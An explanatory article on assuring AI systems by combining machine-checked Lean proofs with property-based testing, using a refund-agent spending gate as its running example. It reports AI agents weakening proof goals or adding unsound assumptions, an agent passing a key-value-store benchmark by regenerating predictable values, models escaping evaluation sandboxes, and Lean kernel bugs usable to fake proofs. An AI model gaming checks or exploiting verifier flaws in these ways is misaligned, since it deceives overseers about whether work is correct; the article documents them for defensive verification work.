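# Combining formal verification and testing to assure AI systems

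## What has to be assured in an AI system, and what kinds of evidence are there?

Formal verification and testing are two ways to check whether software behaves as it should. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. In testing, they run the program and examine its output. Both methods are decades old and work on conventional software. Systems built around artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to verify and test because part of their behaviour comes from data rather than from written rules. Engineers therefore combine the two methods to gain assurance, which is justified confidence that a system will do what the people responsible for it want once it is in use.

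The part whose behaviour comes from data is the learned model, for instance a neural network. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and standards in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and concluded that most definitions blur the line between a model and a system. They proposed that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Commission reasons similarly about AI agents, which are systems that act through other software. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. Sun and colleagues also recount a Chinese court case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were the ones convicted over obscene output, because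 the court traced that output to components they had put around the model.

The code around a model also fails in ordinary ways. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three tools in which a language model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. It traced 37.3% of the bugs to errors in configuration, integration or the interfaces through which programs call one another. The study generally did not count a language model's one-off mistakes as bugs, so we can't use this figure to divide blame between code and model, but it does show that the surrounding code needs evidence of its own. That evidence will not carry over to the model because, as Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding*, understanding the code that invokes a model differs from understanding how the model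 behaves in context.

The environment surrounds both and includes the users, the hardware and the other software that the system calls. Nobody can describe it completely, so every claim about a system depends on an environment model, which is the set of assumptions about inputs, hardware and other software used in checking the claim.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an AI system handle refunds. A language model reads each conversation with a customer and may propose a refund. A parser turns the proposal into a structured request that includes the amount, and sends it to a gate, which is ordinary code that must approve an action before the system carries it out. The gate approves a refund only if the day's total, including that refund, is at most 100. A ledger keeps the total, and a payment client pays the approved refunds. If the total is 60 and the model proposes a refund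 of 30, the gate approves it because the new total would be 90. If the model then proposes a refund of 20, the gate refuses it because the total would reach 110.

The ordinary code has 2,000 lines: 500 in the parser, 100 in the gate, 300 in the ledger and 1,100 in the payment client. The learned model consists of parameters rather than lines of code.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells gates of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a checkpoint outside the agent's code that intercepts each request and checks it against written rules before the agent may use a tool. In an AWS tutorial, the rule permits a refund only if it is below 1,000. The rule doesn't limit the total, so two refunds of 999 both pass. Rules can also take earlier actions into account and keep a running total under a threshold, but according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, they only count actions from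 the same session. If our shop wrote its limit that way and each conversation ran as a separate session, two customers could get 60 each, for a daily total of 120. An owner who asks for refunds to be limited to 100 has not yet specified whether that limit applies per request, per session or per day.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The shop would like to be able to make three claims about its agent.

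| Claim | What the evidence can show | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The approved total never exceeds 100 | It holds for every input | Machine-checked proof |
| The parser never changes an amount | No counterexample among the inputs tried | Property-based testing |
| The model proposes an unjustified refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | At most this rate under these conditions | Conventional testing on sampled conversations |

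No one can run every possible sequence of requests, but a short argument shows that the claim about the total holds for all of them. Let *T* be the day's approved total, which starts at 0. The gate approves a request for an amount *a* only if *T* + *a* ≤ 100, and *T* + *a* then becomes the new total. If the gate refuses, *T* does not change. Neither outcome can raise *T* above 100, so no sequence of requests can. The argument assumes that the ledger always returns the true total and that the gate finishes each request before it takes the next. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof people write in it, can confirm this kind of reasoning.

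The sentence about the parser has the same form as the one about the gate, and in principle someone could prove it too. But the parser has to handle whatever text a language model produces, so the shop tests it. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Here the rule is that the amount in the request equals the amount in the proposal. Every test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether a result is right. For the parser, a simple comparison is enough, because the test program wrote the amount into the proposal and can compare the result with it. A parser that reads "12,50" as 1,250 fails the test, provided that the generator produces amounts with a decimal comma.

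Rules like this tend to break on rare inputs. Lee, Wu and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Proof and Property-Based Testing via Property-Templates in Data-Intensive Computing*, give the example of two commands that strip blanks from the ends of a text, one in the Python language and one in the data-processing system Apache Spark. The commands look interchangeable, but Spark's leaves some blank characters that Python's removes. A generator that never produced those characters would never expose the difference. So if every generated proposal comes through the parser intact, the shop has found no counterexample among the inputs it tried, which is weaker than "never". Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes the general point that no finite set of passed tests can prove a universal property, though a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

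Property-based testing gives a weaker result than proof, but it still has value. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a proof covers all inputs over a model of the system, whereas a property-based test runs the real implementation. If a test finds a violation of a proved property, either the proof is unsound or the model does not match the implementation.

The claim about the learned model is a bound on a rate, Pr(unjustified proposal) < 0.001, so one unjustified refund does not refute it, whereas one altered amount refutes the claim about the parser. The probability depends on the population of conversations, so the claim has to specify which customers, language and time of year it covers. A large enough sample of conversations, judged one by one, can support the bound for the population it came from. It is not evidence about a week when customers hear that a certain story persuades the agent.

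The oracle is harder here as well. Sifakis separates technical systems, whose correctness is a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs, from non-technical ones such as language models, whose output somebody has to interpret. Our gate is technical in this sense, but the model that feeds it is not. Two members of staff may read the same conversation and disagree about whether the refund was justified, and nothing can be proved about that until someone defines "justified" as a mathematical condition. Part of this judgement can be made open to proof. Whether the order exists and whether the goods came back within the return period are facts in a database, which the shop could check with ordinary code. A person, or a substitute for one, still has to judge the rest, such as whether the customer's account of a broken vase is believable.

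The claims also protect against different things. The argument for the gate does not depend on how the model behaves, so even if the model proposes an unjustified refund in every conversation, the loss from approved refunds is at most 100 a day. But the gate does not distinguish justified refunds from unjustified ones. Enough unjustified refunds in the morning would use up the limit, and the gate would then reject every justified refund until midnight.

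In robotics, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly sorts evidence into formal, statistical, empirical and operational kinds, and gives each a main weakness. Formal evidence depends on the fidelity of the model and its assumptions, statistical evidence on how the sample was obtained, and empirical evidence on the range of the tests. Operational evidence, gathered from the system in use, covers only what has already happened and been reported. The paper advises against combining these results into a single score. In the refund agent, for example, a proof about 100 lines of gate code and a language model's 0.1% error rate have no meaningful average. Engineers can instead present the results separately in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026)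 treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in such an argument, and judges its quality partly by how closely the verified model matches the implemented system.

### What a passed check leaves open

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give these dependencies a common form. They had software written by AI coding agents in mind, but the scheme fits any program. It starts with four things: an implementation *P*, the requirements *R* that it should meet, an environment model *M*, and an evaluator *E*, which may be a test suite, a code review or a proof checker. (*M* has nothing to do with the language model.) Developers revise *P* until

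*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

A pass supports the claim that *P* satisfies *R* under *M*, but the shop's owner wants *P* to satisfy the owner's intent *I* in the real world *W*. There can be three gaps between that claim and what the owner wants.

The evaluation gap occurs when *E* accepts a program that violates *R* in some situation that *M* allows. Suppose a programmer makes the gate check whether *T* ≤ 100 before it adds the new amount. The program will pass a test suite whose refunds add up to 90. In use, with the ledger at 80, a request for 30 goes through and the total reaches 110. The specification and assumptions were right, but the tests missed this case. A sound proof closes the gap because it covers every execution that *M* allows. Krentsel and colleagues add the condition that the proof system and its trusted base must be correct. The trusted base is everything that the proof does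 not cover but that must be right for the proof to hold of the running program.

The requirement gap lies between *R* and *I*. It can come from an omission, an ambiguity, a conflict between requirements, or a change in what people want. The owner who said "limit refunds to 100" may have assumed, without saying so, that no single customer would get the whole amount, but a gate that approves one refund of 100 still meets its specification. People often find out what they want by watching a system do something else. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company may realize that it needs human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

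The model gap lies between *M* and *W*. The argument for the gate depended on the assumption that it handles one request at a time. If the shop gets busy and runs two copies of the gate, each may read a total of 60 and approve a refund of 40, so the day ends with a total of 140 even though the proof is still valid. The gap has also appeared in practice, in the isolation of test environments. Krentsel and colleagues report that in three of 141,006 evaluation runs that the AI company Anthropic reviewed, its Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and got into the live systems of three organisations. The evaluations depended on there being no such route.

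Both of these gaps can contribute to a single failure. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the value a client saved under a given key. Its program delivered about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test because it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that a store must keep what clients give it. The model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable, while real values are arbitrary. Fixing only one of these gaps would have left the other in place.

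Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that these two gaps are closed. A formal description of the world is just another *M*, and a proof inside it cannot show that it leaves out nothing important. Intent is also hard to capture in full, because part of it is tacit and part forms only when people see a result. Some of this is true by definition, because their scheme counts any written statement of intent as part of *R*. They allow exceptions for narrow claims. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, the requirement is that the output equal (*x* + *y*) mod 256, there are 65,536 input pairs, and both gaps can close for that property, though not for the circuit's timing or power use. The claim about the approved total is fairly close to this case, while the wish that the shop should treat its customers fairly is at the opposite extreme.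 They write that a proof built on a wrong requirement "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively", and a proof about the total may seem to show that the shop treats its customers fairly even though it provides no evidence of that.

The size of the model gap also depends on what *P* includes. When the shop checks the gate, *P* is the gate's code and the learned model is part of the environment. *M* can allow the learned model to propose anything, so replacing it with a newer one breaks no assumption. When the shop measures the rate of unjustified proposals, *P* is the learned model, and *M* includes the assumption that future conversations will resemble the sampled ones. The shop would then have to measure again if it replaced the model, and might have to if it gained a new kind of customer.

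The distinctions matter most after a failure, because each gap needs a different repair. If the total reached 110 because the gate compared before it added, the shop corrects the code and adds a test for that case. If the total stayed at 100 and the owner is still unhappy, the code was fine and the shop has to change the specification and the checks that enforce it. If two copies of the gate approved refunds at the same moment, the shop has to add simultaneous requests to the environment model and will probably need to rewrite the gate to handle them. After any of these repairs, the shop has to run the check again, because the earlier pass was for a different *P*, *R* or *M*.

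## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A machine-checked proof shows that a precise statement follows from stated definitions and assumptions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which a checker has gone through every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof usually has far too many steps for a person to work through by hand, so people use a proof assistant. For software, the statement is about a mathematical description of the program.

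### Proving that the gate keeps its limit

To turn the argument about the refund gate into such a proof, someone first writes the gate and the limit as definitions. In Lean they could look like this:

```
def step (total amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total + amount ≤ 100 then total + amount else total

def run (start : Nat) (requests : List Nat) : Nat :=
  requests.foldl step start

theorem limit (requests : List Nat) : run 0 requests ≤ 100
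```

`Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers: 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function `step` takes the day's total and a requested amount and returns the new total, and `run` applies `step` to a list of requests in order. With requests of 60, 30 and 20, `run` ends at 90. The final line is the theorem that, for every list of requests, a run that starts at 0 ends with a total of at most 100. Its proof would follow that line. Since the requests made up to any moment also form a list, the theorem covers the total throughout the day.

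A list can have any length, so the proof uses induction. It has to show that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for some list, it also holds for that list with one more request in front. A direct attempt gets stuck. After a first request of 60, the remaining requests start from 60, but the claim only covers runs that start from 0. The way out is to prove something more general, for every starting total *s*:

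if *s* ≤ 100, then run(*s*, *requests*) ≤ 100.

The condition that the total is at most 100 is an invariant, meaning it holds at the start and every step preserves it. If the list is empty, the total stays at *s*, which is at most 100 by assumption. Otherwise, we already know that approving or refusing the first request leaves the total at most 100, so the claim for the shorter list applies to the remaining requests. Setting *s* = 0 gives the theorem.

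The same proof fails for the faulty gate that compares before it adds. That gate approves a request whenever *s* ≤ 100, which does not imply that *s* + *a* ≤ 100, and looking for the reason the proof fails soon leads to the mistake. Failed proofs expose real bugs in this way. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, along with related experimental code. They found a bug in an implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. The faulty function compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. It merged all the differences into one number, subtracted 1 and then shifted the result by 8 bits instead of 16, so a merged difference of 65,535 produced 255, the answer for equal arrays.

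In Lean, the author of a proof doesn't have to write out every logical step. The author gives commands called tactics, such as one that applies induction, and Lean expands them into a complete proof term. A small program, the kernel, then checks that term. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten Lean's soundness, according to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that users can export the proof and check it in a separate process or on another machine. In principle, then, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

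Other tools search for a proof or a counterexample automatically. An automatic solver takes a logical formula and looks for values that satisfy it. For the faulty gate, it would find a total and an amount that exceed the limit, such as 80 and 30. For the correct gate, it would report that no such pair exists. A model checker works through the states that a program can reach. Our gate has only 101 possible totals, but most programs have far too many states for this, and bounded model checkers examine only runs up to a fixed length. Heiser (2021), in *Verification and seL4*, says that theorem proving can handle even infinite state spaces but requires a great deal of labour. Projects often mix the methods. Ho and colleagues describe a cryptographic library at Amazon for which engineers used a proof assistant on the assembly routines and bounded model checking on the C code, to rule out memory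 errors and integer overflow.

### What the proof leaves to trust

The theorem about the gate is short enough for us to see what it omits. It bounds only the approved total, not the money that leaves the account, and it doesn't cover whether a refund is justified. If the payment client sends the refund of 30 twice, the shop pays out 120 while the approved total is 90. The theorem is also about natural numbers, which have no upper limit. Integers in a real program can overflow, which means they jump to a wrong value when a result is too large to store.

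Proofs of well-known programs have had the same kinds of omission. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses leftpad, a function that pads text to a given width. Many people have proved versions of it correct, but the proofs rely on the program's count of the text's length. Some Unicode characters look like one character but count as several, so the padded text can be too short on the screen. Published correctness arguments for binary search, a standard way to look something up in a sorted list, assumed unlimited integers, so the programs could fail on machines where a large sum overflows.

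A gap also remains between `step` and the 100 lines of gate code that the shop runs. Whatever connects the two belongs to the trusted base, which the proof relies on but does not cover. Ho and colleagues spell out the trusted base for their Rust programs. A tool called Charon extracts an intermediate form of each program from the Rust compiler, another called Aeneas translates that form into Lean functions, and AI agents write proofs about those functions. So they have to trust both tools, the Rust compiler, Lean's kernel and the platform that runs the code. They also trust their own descriptions of certain library functions and processor instructions, and they assume that other code meets each function's stated conditions when calling it. The theorems don't cover timing, so an attacker might still learn a key from how long an operation takes. SymCrypt relies on other tools to look for such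 leaks.

Projects also leave code unproved. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the operating-system kernel seL4, reported that its original proof covered 7,500 of 8,700 lines of C, but not the boot code or the 600 lines of assembly. Writing everything in Lean would not remove the problem, because Lean programs depend on Lean's runtime. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes showed that a crafted 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a buffer overflow in that runtime.

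The proofs and intermediate lemmas, however, are outside the trusted base because the kernel checks them. Ho and colleagues can therefore leave most of the proof work to AI agents without trusting the output.

### Statements that are true but useless

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes its statement, but not whether the statement is useful. For example, a gate that refuses every request satisfies our theorem, since its total stays at 0. To exclude such a gate, the shop needs a second theorem stating that `step` returns *total* + *amount* whenever *total* + *amount* ≤ 100. This follows directly from our gate's definition.

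Some statements are true of any gate. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so 100 − 140 equals 0. If the author had written the limit as "100 minus the total is at least 0", the theorem would be true even of a gate that approves everything. A bad assumption can be just as harmful. If the author meant to exclude negative amounts but got the sign wrong and assumed *amount* < 0, the theorem would hold but cover no refunds, because no natural number is below 0.

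In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately altered a formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture so that a valid proof of it would not prove the conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version required only that the sum of the primes minus the even number equal 0, using subtraction that gives 0 instead of a negative result. This made 3 + 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards (for 20, 6 − 20 gives 0). Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. In an audit of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was a real solution only for 6.

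Mistakes that make a statement too strong are easier to notice. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to read such proofs, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile. If a wrong definition would probably make a statement false, then a finished proof is some evidence that the definitions are right. The Xena Project applies this reasoning to a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no one is known to have checked carefully, and the strongest evidence that they are correct is that the proof succeeded. A successful proof is much weaker evidence that a spending limit was stated correctly, because many careless versions of the limit are true.

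Engineers can also test a specification before they rely on it. Ho and colleagues ran their Lean specifications on official test data for the cryptographic standards, and proved properties that the standards should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Our shop could evaluate `run` on requests of 60, 30 and 20. The result should be 90, whereas a gate that refuses everything would give 0.

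### Checking a proof that an AI wrote

Weak statements are more likely when AI agents write proofs, because an agent can finish the job by weakening the statement. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" with unsound assumptions or weakened goals. They forbid agents to edit specifications, axioms or the program while working on a proof, unless a person approves. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them more strictly than honest attempts.

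The Xena Project proposes four questions about a machine-checked Lean proof: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel.

Checking that a formal statement matches the informal one requires a reader who understands both, including every definition that the formal one uses. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and the Xena Project counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that the headline theorem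 was the conjecture itself.

Compiling a proof is mechanical but can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic's Claude produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena Project's author ran out of memory compiling it and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

A Lean proof can compile even when part of it is missing, because the keyword `sorry` can stand in for the missing part. Authors can also declare their own axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including those from imported files. A complete, ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relied on the result of compiled code, so the reader must also trust Lean's compiler. A separate tool, lean4checker, replays the stored proof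 through the kernel and catches theorems that were added to Lean's records without being checked.

The strictest check uses a program called comparator. Our shop would write a file containing `step`, `run` and the two theorems, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the AI would submit its own file with the proofs filled in. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no damage. It then checks that the theorems and all the definitions behind them match the shop's file exactly, that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and that every configured kernel accepts them. Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three standard axioms and that a comparator matched its statement to the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. People remain responsible for the shop's own file, because comparator cannot check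 whether the limit in it is the one the owner wanted.

That human part can go wrong even when every mechanical check succeeds. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how an AI-written website used the Xena Project's questions to check 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files prove. The check also showed that proofs need maintenance. Under the newest release of Lean, two files no longer compiled and eight theorems in the others depended on an extra standard axiom, although nobody had edited the files.

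A checked proof also does not support a separate argument in prose. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version and concludes that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still proves its own statement. The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, but a software team needs only the theorem and can accept any valid proof of it. The paper also argues that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general. That argument matters more to the team, because the owner's wish to "limit refunds to 100" is at least as ambiguous.

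### The Lean defects of August and September 2026

All these checks depend on software that may have bugs. Two unrelated defects in Lean drew particular attention in August and September 2026. The August defect was in the kernel, and the September defect was a mismatch between compiled code and Lean's logic.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains how it worked. When Lean's kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped some of their parameters before checking them. An ill-formed expression in that position led to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report on 28 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges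 that the bug worked even against comparator. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof, because of a separate bug that its developers had just fixed.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the September defect, which the security company found with help from GPT-5.6. When a program extracted one byte of a text at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Someone could use both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. The kernel was sound in this case, and `#print axioms` showed the extra `_native` entry.

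These were not the only defects. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records an earlier kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several more from August. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the release of 14 September repaired the text function and closed three further routes to a contradiction, all of which a researcher at OpenAI had found with internal models. The defects differ in what would have exposed them:

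| Defect | Location | What exposes an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz "disproof") | Kernel | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Results that depended on the order of earlier queries | Kernel | nanoda |
| A skipped check on some projections | Kernel | Not nanoda; probably lean4lean, another checker |
| An overflowing counter that corrupted memory | Runtime | Any kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |
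| Text function with two different results | Compiled code | The list of axioms |

These defects show that acceptance by a single kernel is not enough when the proof comes from an AI system that might look for loopholes. They do not refute Lean's logic. De Moura calls the Collatz bug an implementation error, and the routes closed in September need deliberately constructed input, so those routes are no reason to doubt ordinary proofs that people wrote in good faith.

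Researchers disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel has to do too much because Lean stores complete proof terms. In an older design by Robin Milner, the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create theorems, so the system need not store proofs. Paulson wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all of a new batch of kernel bugs. However, those bugs came from a deliberate search, and nanoda missed a bug in September, so independent checkers reduce the risk but don't remove it.

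Lean has since added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent if the underlying set theory is. Using the official kernel to check that proof is slightly circular, and a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche. The developers also provide a Rust version because they think the same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages. The proof about the gate is less exposed to such bugs than most proofs, because it needs no compiled evaluation and a person can follow its two cases on paper.

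### What a proof costs

Proofs take so much work that most software has long gone without them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009, verifying seL4 had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day and 23 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and implementation.

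Ho and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust, for which agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof. They estimate that verification from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average, though this varies widely between algorithms and models. At that average, verifying all the code would cost tens of thousands of dollars. At seL4's rate, verifying the same number of lines would take about 38 person-years.

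The comparison is rough. The seL4 project included a lot of new research, and an operating-system kernel in C is harder to reason about than cryptographic routines in Rust, whose memory rules remove much of the work. The estimate of a few dollars also seems to cover only the agents' usage, not the experts who built the tools and reviewed the specifications. Ho and colleagues don't quantify the productivity gain because their tools kept changing, but they report that one component took about six months to verify at the start of the project. By the end, an agent could formalize, implement and verify an entire additional algorithm in about a week, and people needed a few days to review the work.

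Mathematics has seen a similar change. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, while Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

People save the most work on the proofs, which the kernel can check. They still have to review the specification. In the SymCrypt work, its core has 2,827 lines, about one for every 44 lines of proof. They must also read the main theorems and their conditions, and Ho and colleagues consider careful human review of those statements essential.

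## What does property-based testing establish?

Unlike the proof about the gate, a property-based test runs the shop's real code, but it can check a rule only on the inputs it generates. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) describes such tests as formal specifications that a computer can execute. The most widely used library today is Hypothesis, for Python. In 2026, its developers released a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories.

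### The parts of a test

In Hypothesis, a test of our gate could look like this:

```
@given(total=integers(0, 100), amount=integers(0, 2**32 - 1))
def test_gate(total, amount):
    assert gate(total, amount) == (total + amount <= 100)
```

The first line sets up the generator, which picks a total from 0 to 100 and an amount from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits. The last line requires the gate to approve exactly those requests that keep the total at or below 100. On the left, `gate` calls the shop's own code. The comparison on the right is the oracle, which computes the correct answer separately. Hypothesis runs the function on many pairs of numbers and reports a failure if the two sides differ.

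Before reporting a failure, the tool shrinks it by simplifying the failing input for as long as the test still fails. De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2027) demonstrate this in *Property-based testing in Python* with an addition function that wrongly subtracts whenever its first number is above 10,000. The test checks that swapping the two numbers does not change the result. Hypothesis reports the counterexample 10,001 and 1, which shows the programmer where the fault begins.

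The study also classified a random sample of 367 tests from open-source Python projects. About 30% compare the program with an implementation the developers trust. Another 14% check a round trip, such as encoding text and then decoding it. The shop's test of its parser is close to a round trip.

A rule can be too weak to exclude bugs, just as a theorem can. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates property-based testing with a test that a sorting function returns its numbers in ascending order. A function that loses some of the numbers can pass that test. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a function, which turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The paper's test catches the bug with a second rule, that the output must contain the same elements as the input.

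### An overflow in the gate

Suppose the shop's code uses 32-bit unsigned integers instead of the natural numbers in the proof. If a sum reaches 4,294,967,296 (2³²), the computer subtracts that number from it. With a total of 50 and a request for 4,294,967,290, the sum should be 4,294,967,340, but it wraps around to 44. The gate compares 44 with 100 and approves a refund of more than four billion.

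The ledger now shows 44, so a test that only checks whether the recorded total is at most 100 would pass. The test above correctly fails because Python's integers don't overflow, so the oracle computes the true sum. If the oracle had also used 32-bit arithmetic, it would have produced the same wrong total and the test would have passed. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines expected values that change with the fault in this way. In one module, 13 property-based tests caught 12 planted faults. After a fix to what the tests compared against, the same 13 tests caught 21.

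Even a good oracle needs an input that triggers the fault. At a total of 50, the sum wraps only for amounts of at least 4,294,967,246, which leaves 50 faulty amounts out of about 4.3 billion. If a fault affects a share *p* of the generated inputs, and the test draws *n* inputs independently, the chance of missing it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a fault that affects one input in a thousand, *p* is 0.001, and 100 inputs miss it about 90% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs. Reaching 5% for the overflow takes about 257 million inputs when amounts are drawn uniformly.

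Programs often fail at the edge of a range, so a better generator chooses edge values more often. Suppose one amount in 20 is the largest 32-bit number. Added to a total of 50, that amount makes the sum wrap to 49, so *p* is at least 0.05 and 100 inputs miss the fault at most about 0.6% of the time. The program and the rule haven't changed, but "100 tests passed" is now far stronger evidence against this fault. The shop therefore has to specify the generator when it reports that *n* inputs produced no counterexample. Because *p* is a share of generated inputs, it is also a poor guide to how often real customers or attackers will send an amount that triggers the fault.

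When test inputs are drawn independently, the number needed to find a fault grows in proportion to the fault's rarity. Theorem Labs promotes a technique that combines property-based testing with partial evaluation, which computes parts of a program in advance. According to the company, the amount of testing needed then grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

A generator can also hide a fault by never producing the inputs that trigger it. The blog post *Rust testing or verifying* (2020) tests a function that adds two 32-bit numbers, checking that the sum is at least as large as each of them. The generator picks numbers from 0 to 999, so no sum can overflow and the test passes. A verification tool then confirms the same rule, but only for that range. Our shop could make this mistake by assuming that nobody would ever request billions. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing*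 argues that writing such tests exposes the assumptions behind both the software and the tests, and that many of these turn out to be wrong.

Writing a good generator is hard for people and for AI systems. De Oliveira and colleagues found that 37% of 213 questions about property-based testing on the programming forum Stack Overflow concerned generating data. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. AI agents had to find the relevant rule in a library's documentation and write a generator that reached the rare cases. When told to use Hypothesis, they found between 42% and 83% of the bugs, depending on the model. A suitable generator could have triggered every bug, but even the best agent's tests would have passed with about a sixth of the bugs still in place. The models tended to miss different hard bugs,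 however, and together they found nearly all the bugs.

When a bug gets past the tests, matklad (2026) recommends in *Finding Bugs* that the developer first treat the miss as a bug in the test generator. The developer should change the generator until it finds the bug and related ones, and only then repair the program. For the gate, that would mean generating large amounts in general, since adding only 4,294,967,290 to the test inputs would protect against little else.

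### Sequences of calls and reference versions

The overflow cannot happen on the first request of the day, because 0 plus any 32-bit amount fits in 32 bits. A test that sends a single request to an empty ledger will never find it, whatever the amount, so the generator has to produce sequences of requests. Ninety-four of the bugs that Jing and colleagues planted require either a sequence of calls or a comparison between several runs.

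Shrinking is especially useful for sequences. Suppose the test fails on requests for 20, 30, 4,294,967,290 and 7. The tool can drop the 20 and the 7, because the other two still cause an overflow. It can then lower the 30 to 6, but no further. The shrunk counterexample is 6 followed by 4,294,967,290. These add up to exactly 2³², which is a strong hint about the cause.

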